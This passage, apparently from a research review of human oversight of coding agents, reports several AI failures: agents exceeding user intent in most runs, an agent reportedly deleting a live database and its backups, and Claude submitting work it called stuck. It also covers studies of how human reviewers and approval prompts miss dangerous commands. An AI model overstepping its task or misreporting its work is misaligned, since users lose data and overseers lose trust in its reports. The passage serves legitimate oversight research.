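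Telling the second agent to look for bugs reduced the share of failures given at least a 70% chance of working from 72% to 45%, though it raised the cost per task for GPT from 23 to 52 cents. One change was supposed to make a search identifier available to users. The ordinary reviewing agent gave it an 85% chance of working. The bug-hunting agent found that a later step would still leave the identifier out, and gave it 25%. The instruction also seemed to help Claude and Gemini distinguish failures from successes, but with only 100 tasks the improvement could be due to chance.

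Watching for a drop in confidence during the work was not much better. Claude's confidence fell in 97% of attempts, and the average drop was slightly larger in successful attempts (46 percentage points) than in failed ones (38).

A team that learns only from reviewed work may never discover that its agent is overconfident. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) study a system that learns how accurate a model is at each confidence level, but sees the correct answer only when it sends a case to an expert. If it overestimates the accuracy at one level early on, it stops sending those cases and never receives the evidence that would correct the estimate. Their algorithm assumes the lowest accuracy that the evidence so far supports, so it sends more cases while evidence is scarce. They tested it on mathematics and medical questions and assumed that the experts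 were always right. A software team could apply the same idea by having people review some of the changes the agent is confident about.

### How often Claude Code asks and users interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions with Claude Code and with Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build agents on its models. The study divides Claude Code sessions into turns, each of which begins when Claude starts working and ends when Claude finishes, Claude asks a question or the user interrupts.

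In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude asked for clarification more often as tasks got harder, and users interrupted more often too. Claude asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic shows the exact rates in a chart. The software company Cosmic reports that on the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted in 7.1%.

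Anthropic sees this as a sign that Claude has some calibration about its own uncertainty, but warns that Claude may ask needless questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that features such as plan mode may affect the rate. An agent that asks often may still judge poorly when to ask. *CLEAT* (2026), which trains agents to ask, finds that methods with similar asking rates can differ substantially in how accurately they judge whether a question is needed.

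Anthropic also had Claude sort the reasons for stopping into groups. These were the most common:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or give it technical background | 32% |
| To collect test results or other diagnostics | 21% | Claude was taking too long, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
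| To request credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 13% of Claude's stops were to clarify a vague request, although it probably also stopped to offer a choice between approaches in some cases because the user's wishes were unclear. Nearly a third of users' interruptions supplied context or corrections. In some of those cases, Claude had presumably carried on when it should have asked.

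Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% among users with around 10 sessions. Anthropic attributes this to new users approving each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

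The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same figures more cautiously. It calls the increase in interruptions slight and notes that even experienced users leave more than 90% of steps alone. This objection is fair, because automatic approval removes the person's decision from every action in a session, and four more interruptions per 100 turns replace only a small share of those decisions. The figures also can't show whether a user who didn't interrupt was watching closely or had left the room.

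Some of the change may not come from users learning to supervise. Anthropic notes that its default settings push new users towards approving each action, and that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study appeared in February was averaging about five a day. These heavy users may have worked differently from the start. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

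The longest turns became harder to watch between October 2025 and January 2026, as the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It then declined somewhat. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. On the public API, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic treats both percentages as upper bounds because Claude classified the actions and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

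### Whether agents ask at the right moment

Unlike usage data, benchmarks can show which questions an agent should have asked, because their designers remove information on purpose and know what is missing.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, took 300 tasks that leading models could usually solve, half in software engineering and half in database queries. They planted three to five gaps in each, such as a missing value, an ambiguous requirement or two instructions that contradict each other. Agents could put questions to a language model that played a knowledgeable colleague and answered only if the question was about one of the gaps. These are the results for the software tasks, with success meaning that at least one of three attempts worked:

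| Model | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were relevant | Success with full information | Success when it had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 23.5% | 56.5% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.0% | 52.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.2% | 47.5% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.6% | 26.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

All four models missed most of the gaps, and a large share of their questions were unnecessary. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest success rate when it had to ask, but nearly three quarters of its questions were irrelevant. It did better on database queries, where its questions addressed 61% of the gaps and 54% of those questions were relevant.

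The fall in success rates probably exaggerates the problem in ordinary work. Trinh and colleagues chose gaps that an agent could not fill by searching or guessing, and missing one was enough to fail the task. In many real projects, a sensible default would do. The benchmark also counts a question as irrelevant if it doesn't match a planted gap, even if a real developer would have welcomed it.

Agents don't always act on the uncertainty they express. In 45% of one group of Claude's failures, the model wrote that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway. Training can help. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, with a reward of 0.3 for each relevant question, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and a final reward based on the share of gaps it found. Its questions improved, and it solved more tasks. Training on database queries alone also improved its questions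 on software tasks.

A second benchmark tests whether agents ask more when a mistake would do more damage. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,208 instructions for 69 operations tasks, such as deleting old branches or restarting a service. They varied how clearly each instruction stated the action, how clearly it identified the target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread to shared or live systems. They gave the instructions to the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, with approval prompts switched off.

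The agents asked more often when the target was unclear, but the possible damage hardly affected how often they asked. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would be contained and in 64.0% when it could spread. Ji and colleagues suggest that an unclear target gives the agent something specific to ask about, such as which of three branches to delete, while a dangerous command with a clear target does not.

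The agents also failed to ask often enough about unclear targets. When they acted on an instruction that named its target exactly, they did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of runs. With the vaguest targets, that share fell to 8.6%, and they changed the wrong thing in 75.1% of runs. Across the five combinations of agent and model, the agent went beyond what the user intended in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which it acted. Most of the combinations used small, cheap models, and stronger ones may do better.

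Whether an agent asks the user a question depends partly on the software around the model. One small OpenAI model asked in 31.8% of runs inside Codex but in only 10.5% inside OpenCode, where it more often stopped with a plan or a trial run. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex gives the model a more obvious way to ask.

The timing of a clarification also matters. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) withheld one piece of information from an agent and supplied it at different points in the work. On a set of short tool-use tasks, the agent succeeded in 78% of cases when told the goal after 10% of the expected steps, 50% when told after 30%, and 40% when never told. Information about which data to use lost its value more gradually.

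In coding tasks, agents that learned the goal 90% of the way through still succeeded in 71% of cases, compared with 46% for those that never learned it. This contradicts the abstract's claim that an answer arriving after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than no answer. The results cover only 18 versions of coding tasks, but they suggest that a late question about code is usually better than none, perhaps because the agent can still rewrite the code. In separate sessions on simulated office work, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did ask, their first question came on average 43% and 50% of the way through, respectively, which is late for a question about the goal.

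An agent that asks all its questions at the start can miss the many gaps that become visible only as it explores. For example, it may find seven similar rating columns and no indication of which one the user means. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the description of a database task, it asked about 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could also access the database. An agent should therefore settle the goal first, then explore the code, and ask about any new gap before building much on a guess.

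### Stops by the agent, the user or a rule

Asking the user works best when the agent can notice that it might be misunderstanding the request, such as whether to move the addresses of closed accounts, since users generally know what they meant. It doesn't help when the agent is confident but wrong, and results from Ji and colleagues suggest that agents can't be relied on to pause when an action is dangerous.

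Developers can interrupt the agent to stop problems that it doesn't recognise. They may see it editing the wrong table, or remember a constraint that nobody wrote down. But they have to be watching and react in time, which is realistic for a long series of edits but not for a deletion that takes less than a second.

A rule enforced outside the agent works regardless of how confident the agent is or whether anyone is watching. Ji and colleagues describe a 2026 incident at PocketOS, which made software for car-rental businesses. An agent reportedly working on a test environment deleted the live database and its backups. A rule requiring approval for any deletion in the live system could have prevented this if the agent had no way to bypass it. The researchers recommend keeping a person involved when agents change shared systems such as deployment and network traffic, and consider full autonomy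 reasonable where a mistake can affect only one contained item. Requiring approval for live deletions is compatible with Anthropic's warning against requiring it for every action, because deletions are only a small share of what an agent does.

Rules are poor at catching misunderstandings, because commands that copy the right addresses look the same as commands that copy the wrong ones. Some faults escape all three kinds of stop. Suppose the agent's script silently drops the apartment number from long addresses. The agent is confident, the developer sees nothing unusual, and every command is permitted. Only a test or a review of the finished script is likely to find the fault. The team has to choose that script for review using something other than the agent's confidence, such as how much customer data the script changes.

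## Why reviewers miss errors: fatigue, habituation and misplaced confidence

Sending the address script to a reviewer helps only if the reviewer notices that it drops apartment numbers. People often miss visible errors, for reasons that are hard for an observer to tell apart. A developer who approves a harmful command may be tired, may have stopped reading a familiar prompt, or may trust that the agent has already checked the command. A break would help only if the developer was tired.

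### Five causes and what helps with each

| Cause | What happens | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Long mental effort leaves the reviewer less able to concentrate | Breaks, shorter sessions, sharing the work |
| Habituation | The reviewer responds less and less to a prompt that keeps appearing | Fewer prompts, and a different look for the important ones |
| Loss of vigilance | Attention drifts while the reviewer watches for something that hardly ever happens | Short periods of watching, or stops that require an answer |
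| Missing rare targets | The reviewer expects every item to be harmless and refuses only the most alarming | Fewer harmless items in the queue, and a clear idea of what a miss costs |
| Over-reliance on automation | The reviewer takes the agent's output or an automated check as proof that the work is right | Evidence that doesn't come from the agent, and feedback on missed errors |

"Approval fatigue" can refer to several of these causes. Anthropic uses the term for people who stop paying close attention to what they approve, without specifying why. The cause matters when a team chooses a remedy. A developer who has approved 3,000 harmless network prompts will probably click as quickly on Monday morning as on Friday evening, because rest restores concentration but doesn't change what the developer has learned to expect from the prompt.

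Reviewers can lose vigilance even when they aren't working hard. Someone who watches an agent edit files for 40 minutes may have done almost nothing, and removing prompts would leave them with even less to do.

Over-reliance can affect even an alert reviewer who sees only one item a day. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on two such biases. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Anchoring bias makes people more likely to agree with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own. Reducing the number of prompts changes neither bias. Asking reviewers for their own view before showing them the agent's would address anchoring more directly.

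Reviewers sometimes approve harmful actions for reasons other than inattention. Salerno and colleagues suggest that repeated approval can reflect delivery pressure. A developer with an hour left before a deadline may knowingly approve a prompt without reading it. Prompts can also omit information the reviewer needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 reports and finds 31 in which the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. One example is "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains, so developers can't tell from the command alone whether it is safe.

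### Anthropic's planted-command experiment

Anthropic measured how often people stop a dangerous command, and published the result in August 2026 when it announced that auto mode would become Claude Code's default. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it never ran anything dangerous.

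The testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode's automated reviewer, which Anthropic calls a classifier, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused six that the classifier allowed. The remaining figures follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
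|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

With this many testers, chance could shift the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way, so it can't account for the gap.

The table also shows that these testers would have added little as a second check. They refused 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5.2% of those it allowed (six of 116). If their misses were unrelated to the classifier's, the testers should have caught about 16 of the 116. Together, the classifier and the testers stopped 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

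These results deserve caution because Anthropic published them a week before changing its default setting, in an article arguing for the change. The company's interest in the change doesn't make the counts wrong, but an independent team might have chosen different commands or recruited different people.

It is also unclear how much the testers knew about shell commands. They are described as professional testers in Anthropic's text but as "paid developers" in the chart's caption, which Willison (2026) reproduces on his weblog. A tester who doesn't know what a command does may read it carefully and still approve it. The remedy would then be training or a clearer prompt.

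The setting could have biased the result in either direction. The testers had no code of their own to lose and could reasonably assume that a study environment would contain any damage. Both would make them less careful than developers working on a live product. But people who know somebody is evaluating them may take more care than they would at their own desks.

The article gives no false-alarm rate for either the testers or the classifier in the test. A reviewer who refused every command would have a 100% detection rate, so that rate alone can't show which reviewer is better overall. The experiment provides an estimate of *q* but not of *r* in the formula for the value of a review.

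Even if developers working on their own projects caught dangerous commands three times as often as these testers did, they would stop only 41% of them. A team that relies on permission prompts shouldn't assume that its reviewers do much better unless it has measured their detection rate.

### The fall from 17% to 5%

Detection also fell as sessions went on. Testers refused the planted command about 17% of the time when they met it early, but only about 5% of the time after they had answered 50 or more prompts. The classifier's detection rate stayed flat throughout.

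Each session contained only one planted command, so the two percentages describe different testers and don't directly measure the same people getting worse. Anthropic says that the command appeared partway through the session, but not whether the vendor chose its position at random.

Suppose the command always appeared after 15 minutes. Testers who spent 30 seconds on each prompt would have answered 30 prompts by then, and those who spent five seconds would have answered 180. If the slower testers caught the command 17% of the time and the faster ones 5%, the results would show the same fall even though nobody's performance had changed. Choosing the command's position at random before each session would make this explanation much weaker.

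If the decline is real, its cause is uncertain. After 50 harmless prompts, a tester may be tired, may have stopped paying attention to a familiar prompt, or may have concluded that this environment contains no dangerous commands. An experiment could help separate these explanations by giving some testers a break after 40 prompts and showing others a prompt with a new design. Fatigue would be the likely cause if the break restored detection, and habituation if only the new design did.

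The same uncertainty applies to models of fatigue, including Turan's, in which escalating more decisions eventually makes a system less safe. Turan presents this as a modelling result that still needs to be tested in a study with people.

### What a 97% approval rate shows

Careful and careless reviewers can both produce the 97% approval rate that Anthropic reports for Claude Code users. Suppose 10 of 1,000 prompts are for harmful commands. One developer reads every prompt and refuses eight of the harmful commands and, by mistake, 22 harmless ones. Another reads nothing and refuses 30 prompts at random. Both approve 97% of the prompts, but the first stops 80% of the harmful commands and the second stops 3% on average. A team can't tell them apart without knowing which commands they refused, so the planted-command experiment is much stronger evidence of poor review than the approval rate.

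In March 2026, Anthropic put the approval rate at 93%. The rate has risen since then, and the rise is just as hard to interpret. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have proposed fewer commands worth refusing. Users who dislike prompts may also have switched to other modes, so a different group of people now answers them.

The 39% rejection rate for plans doesn't measure users' attention either. A plan can be safe and still not be what the user wanted, and rejecting it is an easy way to ask for changes. If about 39% of plans need changing and 3% of commands deserve refusal, reviewers who were equally careful with both would produce these rates.

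Users' settings give a better idea of how many people want the prompts to stop. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. According to Anthropic, 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% have similarly broad rules for an interpreter such as Python or Node. It is unclear whether these percentages are of all active users or only those with a rule. At least once, 62% of users have bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

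*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) suggests that many of these users simply want the prompt to go away. Of its 16 participants, 13 said they used "Always Allow" to dismiss prompts, and three said they read prompts carefully. The sample is tiny and the answers are self-reported. Some users may also have decided sensibly that their work carries little risk.

The same study suggests a partial remedy. Its software, Conleash, lets people limit a permission, for example to files in one folder. Participants granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often with Conleash as with the comparison system. Some people may allow everything forever because the only other option offered is to answer the same question again.

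### How rarity lowers detection

Even a rested, attentive reviewer who is fairly good at recognising danger can miss most threats because threats are rare. Signal detection theory, a standard model of judgments made under uncertainty, explains how this can happen.

Suppose each command gives the reviewer an impression of danger that can be measured on a scale. Harmless commands average 0 and dangerous ones average 2, and both vary around their averages with a standard deviation of 1. The two groups overlap, so some harmless commands seem worse than some dangerous ones. The reviewer refuses everything above a cut-off. If *p* is the base rate, the cut-off that leads to the fewest mistakes overall is:

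cut-off = 1 + ½ · ln((1 − p) / p)

When 34% of commands are dangerous, the best cut-off is 1.33 and the reviewer catches 75% of them. When 1% are dangerous, the best cut-off rises to 3.30 and the reviewer catches only 10%, despite being equally able to tell dangerous commands from safe ones. With so few dangerous commands, the false alarms added by a lower cut-off would outnumber the misses it prevented.

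Removing harmless commands from the queue helps reviewers catch dangerous ones. If a filter removed nine in ten harmless commands and kept every dangerous one, the share of dangerous commands would rise from 1% to about 9%, and the same reviewer would catch 44% of them.

Giving misses more weight than false alarms helps even more. If a miss counts 50 times as much as a false alarm, as in Turan's penalties, the best cut-off at a base rate of 1% drops to 1.34, and detection returns to 74%. The reviewer also refuses 9% of harmless commands, or about nine for every dangerous command in the queue. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much work a mistaken refusal causes. Reviewers have less reason to hesitate to refuse a command if they know that the agent can easily try another way.

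The numbers are invented, and people don't calculate cut-offs like this. But the model shows that reviewers can miss harmful commands without being careless, and that telling them to concentrate may not help if they have adjusted to seeing almost only harmless ones.

An online game offers a rough comparison with Anthropic's experiment, though threats were much more common in the game. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions, in which players approved or denied a coding agent's commands against the clock. About 34% of the commands were threats, and players caught about two thirds of them on average, nearly five times the catch rate in Anthropic's experiment.

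The gap is in the direction the model predicts, but the base rate was one of several differences. Players knew they were looking for threats, had chosen to play a security game, saw different commands and lost points for mistakes. Some reached a high detection rate by blocking too many safe commands. Although 35.2% of players caught every threat, only 20.8% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands.

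The results are more useful for showing which threats people miss. Players missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that erases the whole disk. They missed 35.0% of commands that went beyond the agent's task, such as reading a file of cloud passwords. They most often missed "npm run analyze", which 64.7% of players approved. It runs a script defined in the project's settings, and the log just above the prompt showed that the script would send a report to an outside server. Players missed 52.5% of threats concealed by a script name like this, compared with 28.4% of other attempts to steal data.

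Players also refused harmless commands that looked destructive. They blocked a command to delete a build output folder 45% of the time, although the next build would recreate it. Both mistakes suggest that many players judged commands by their wording. A prompt that showed the script's contents beside its name, or stated that a folder was easy to rebuild, might help more than extra time.

In the game, miss rates fell over the first few commands and rose again towards the end of a session. This happened in sessions of every length, but the late rise is weak evidence of fatigue because, as the game's author points out, players may have rushed as the clock ran out.

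### Confident reviewers and silent defects

People answering permission prompts make a quick decision about one command. Reviewers of finished code usually have more time and evidence, but they can still trust the wrong evidence. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks and a coding agent whose output the researchers controlled. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it contained a silent defect, which broke one of the requirements but passed the automated checks, and in the remaining two it contained a visible failure, which made the checks fail. Participants had to pass the checks before handing in their work, and the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

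Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. For 34 (79%) of the 43 defects they failed to fix, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was nearly as high when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed one. The time they spent was a better indicator of whether they had fixed a defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they had and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they hadn't.

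Most of the misses happened even though participants had reviewed the code. In 65 of the 71 cases, they evaluated it in at least one way beyond running the required checks. In 23 cases they did only something generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or telling the agent to check its own work. In 40 cases they examined a risk connected to the requirements, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that exposed the defect. Of those 35, participants overlooked what the evidence meant in five cases and recognised the defect but failed to fix it in another four.

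One task was to add up a customer's charges and refunds. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example wouldn't necessarily reveal this, and neither would testing a cancelled charge. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero. A reviewer could run a dozen other tests, see them all pass and feel sure that the code was right.

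Fatigue is a poor explanation for these misses, because performance improved during the session. Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round of three tasks and 18 of 35 in the second. They did additional checks equally often in both rounds, but more of their second-round checks targeted something that could actually be wrong. Between the rounds, the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had turned out. This feedback barely changed their confidence. It may have caused the improvement, though practice could have contributed too.

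Over-reliance on passing checks fits the results better than fatigue does, because rest would have done little for a participant who believed that a pass was enough. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that software should show which requirements the checks leave untested, but they didn't try this. A team could similarly ask the reviewer to name one requirement that no test covers and work out an example for it.

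Visible failures got participants' attention, which was almost inevitable because a failed check prevented them from submitting their work and a comment explained the problem. The result shows that an explicit failure can lead people to investigate, but it isn't a detection rate comparable to the 39%.

The extra attention after a visible failure may not last. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the difference may be much smaller than it looks. If the difference is real, the effect of an occasional warning about agents' mistakes would wear off after the next success.

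The 39% detection rate is an average over six chosen defects. Rates ranged from 8% for code that wrongly merged back-to-back classes in a timetable to 75% for the ignored refunds. Two thirds of the tasks contained a defect, which gave participants more reason for suspicion than a reliable agent would. But at least one participant put in less effort because the tasks felt unimportant.

Programming skill seemed to matter more than experience with agents. Beginners fixed 16.7% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so these percentages are rough. People who often delegated work to AI did no better than those who rarely did. For the address script, a team would probably do better with a reviewer who knows databases than with one who often uses coding agents.

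### Attention that follows the agent

Supervising an agent can also change where people look. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied websites that manipulate their visitors, for example with a pre-ticked consent box. Each of 22 participants completed eight tasks alone and oversaw OpenAI's browser agent Operator on eight others by watching recordings, which they could pause or skip to show that they wanted to intervene.

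Participants avoided the manipulation more often when supervising than when working alone for ten of the 16 designs they encountered, equally often for four and less often for two. With pre-selected settings, for example, they avoided it 80% of the time when supervising and 33% when working alone. Yet they noticed manipulation less often when supervising. When asked, they reported seeing none 66% of the time, compared with 59% when working alone.

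Tang and colleagues attribute this to attentional tunnelling, in which people concentrate on the path the agent has chosen. Several participants looked only at the product the agent selected and ignored the others on the page. They avoided many of the traps by stopping the agent when it did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms. The choice of agent may also have helped, since the researchers picked Operator because it had avoided manipulation better than the other agents they tested.

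The study's percentages don't transfer to code review, because it involved shopping and other everyday web tasks and only about 11 people saw each design in each condition. Code reviewers' attention could plausibly narrow in the same way, though. A reviewer who reads only the lines an agent changed may overlook a file that the agent should have changed but didn't. A list of the files that use the old address column might bring that file to the reviewer's attention, but a break or a shorter queue would not.

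*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tests more directly whether fewer prompts lead to better decisions. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an everyday assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or denied all 18 actions and blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones. For another group, a model automatically allowed eight harmless actions and passed on the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones. This group blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions.

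The filter removed 44% of the prompts and raised the share of unrequested actions in the queue from 39% to 70%, but people did no better at blocking them. If reviewers miss more targets when targets are rare, they should have improved. However, the session took only about 11 minutes, so there was little fatigue or habituation for the filter to relieve, and unrequested actions were already common in the unfiltered queue. The result shows that people can approve many unwanted actions even when the queue is short, but not what would happen if a team cut 700 prompts to 100.

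Another group wrote its own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. These participants chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the software then asked about an action they hadn't requested, they approved it 66.8% of the time. The group that answered every prompt approved 40.3% of the same actions. Writing the rules may have made people feel safe, but we can't conclude that from this comparison, because those most opposed to a kind of action could forbid it outright, so the software never asked them about it. Yan also assigned some later recruits only to this group. Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control.

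Some of these approvals probably weren't errors. In the group that saw every prompt, 30 of 34 people approved a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight. The user hadn't requested the call but might have welcomed it. Only seven approved a public post announcing that the user was travelling. Before counting an approval as a miss, a team should check whether the reviewer would object to the action once they understood it.

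### Skills that fade

The causes discussed so far act within a session or over a few weeks. Mitchell and colleagues argue that relying on AI for a long time also erodes the skills reviewers need. They build on what Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation. The more an automated system does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when it fails and they have to take over.

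The paper applies this to developers who no longer follow the code closely. Some treat an agent's plan as an accurate account of what it will do, or assume code is correct because it passes its tests. Experienced developers may also rely too much on the agent when working in an unfamiliar programming language.

This is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing. It doesn't follow code reviewers over time to see whether they catch fewer errors. The difference between beginners and advanced programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* suggests that a loss of programming skill would lead to more missed defects, which makes the concern plausible.

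Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organisations train overseers to recognise signs of fatigue, rotate them to protect their attention, and give them ways to maintain their expertise. Rotation could help with fatigue and vigilance, but it won't preserve a skill that nobody on the team practises. To keep those skills, developers would have to write some of the difficult code themselves, such as an occasional database script, and accept that those tasks will take longer.

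## Dividing limited review time: coverage against fatigue

When a team doesn't have time for every worthwhile review, it has to compare each one with the reviews it would displace. It also has to consider whether a reviewer who takes on more items will catch fewer errors in each.

### Loss prevented per minute

Suppose first that a reviewer has 240 minutes and works equally well all day. Coding agents have produced three kinds of change: migrations, which move data or alter the structure of a database; dependency updates, which install newer versions of outside libraries; and refactors, which reorganise code that should keep behaving as before. The figures are invented, and the losses already allow for errors that the reviewer would miss.

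| Change | Number waiting | Loss prevented per review | Minutes per review | Loss prevented per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Migration | 10 | $400 | 20 | $20 |
| Dependency update | Many | $30 | 3 | $10 |
| Refactor | Many | $200 | 40 | $5 |

A reviewer who ranks changes by loss prevented per review starts with the ten migrations, which take 200 minutes, and spends the remaining 40 on one refactor, for a total of $4,200 in prevented losses. A reviewer who ranks them by loss prevented per minute also starts with the migrations, but then reviews 13 updates in 39 of the remaining minutes, which brings the total to $4,390.

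The last minutes of review in this day each prevent about $10 in losses. Another hour would cover 20 more updates and prevent another $600, so a minute of review is worth $10 to the team, even if the developer is paid only $2 for it. This $10 is the implied price of a minute. Reviewing a refactor takes 40 minutes, costs $80 in wages and prevents $200 in losses, so it looks worthwhile on its own. But at the implied price, those 40 minutes are worth $400, so the team should skip that review.

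The price of a minute of review depends on how much time is available. With only 180 minutes, the reviewer could not finish the migrations, and the price would be $20. If the team ran out of updates to review, the spare time would go to refactors and the price would fall to $5. Once a team has a rough price, several reviewers can apply it separately without keeping a shared ranking.

Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, prove a related result for tasks that either people or AI models can do. The best policy subtracts a "shadow price" from each worker's expected accuracy on a task and assigns the task to the worker with the highest result. Workers in greater demand have a higher shadow price, so they receive only tasks where they have a large advantage. The paper defines capacity as a share of tasks, so its model doesn't account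 for some tasks taking longer than others.

Their method for finding the prices is simple enough to copy. If a worker should receive 10% of tasks, a counter rises by 0.9 each time they receive one and falls by 0.1 each time they don't, but never drops below zero. The higher the count, the less likely the worker is to receive the next task. Similarly, a team could raise its price per minute when reviewers run over their hours and lower it when they have time to spare.

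Ranking by loss per minute can prevent slightly less loss than the best choice because reviews can't be split. If only five updates were waiting, the reviewer would finish them with 25 minutes left, too few for a refactor, and would have prevented $4,150 in losses. Skipping the updates and reading one refactor would prevent $4,200. The shortfall is always smaller than the value of the first review that didn't fit, so it rarely matters when a day contains many small reviews.

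The team can also choose how long each review lasts. Suppose the first ten minutes on a migration prevent $340 of the $400 in losses, and the next ten prevent only $60. Each of those later minutes prevents $6 in losses, which is less than a minute spent on updates would prevent. Stopping each migration review after ten minutes would leave time for 46 updates and raise the day's total to $4,780. But if reviewers tend to find the serious errors late in a review, cutting it short would be a mistake.

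### Learning who should decide

A team with several reviewers also has to decide who reads what. Learning to defer is a family of methods for choosing whether a model or a person should decide each case. Chow's rule sends a case to a person when the model's confidence is too low, whereas learning to defer also estimates how likely the person is to be right. If the model has a 60% chance of being right and the available expert has a 55% chance, the model should decide the case.

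In the basic version of learning to defer, training penalises the system for the model's errors on cases it keeps and for the person's errors on cases it hands over. With several experts and no limits on their time, the best rule gives each case to whoever is most likely to be right. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* that this rule could send every case to one outstanding expert.

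DeCCaF (deferral under cost and capacity constraints) has three parts. A classifier estimates the probability that a case is fraudulent. A second model, trained on past decisions, estimates how likely each analyst is to judge that case correctly. It needs only one analyst's decision per case, while the earlier methods for several experts required every expert to have judged every training case. A solver then assigns a whole batch of cases, such as a day's, to maximise the expected number of correct decisions without exceeding any analyst's limit. The training gives more weight to cases where a mistake would cost more.

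The workload limits apply to each batch because a workload that is balanced over a month can still overload people on a single day. The limits can also change between batches as analysts take days off, and changing them doesn't require retraining the models.

Assigning cases as a batch can give better results than assigning them one by one. Suppose Ana judges 90% of migrations and 85% of refactors correctly, and Ben judges 60% of migrations and 80% of refactors correctly. Each has time for one review. If the refactor comes first, it goes to Ana because she is better at it, and Ben gets the migration. The expected number of correct decisions is then 0.85 + 0.60 = 1.45. Giving Ana the migration and Ben the refactor raises it to 0.90 + 0.80 = 1.70.

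Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on synthetic bank-account applications modelled on real ones, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. An alert model flagged suspicious applications, and DeCCaF divided these between a classifier and nine simulated analysts. The six scenarios combined two alert rates with three weights for a false alarm relative to a missed fraud. DeCCaF reduced the weighted total of errors by 8.4% on average. It clearly beat an earlier learning-to-defer method in five scenarios. In the sixth, where false alarms had a low weight, it did no better than assigning cases at random.

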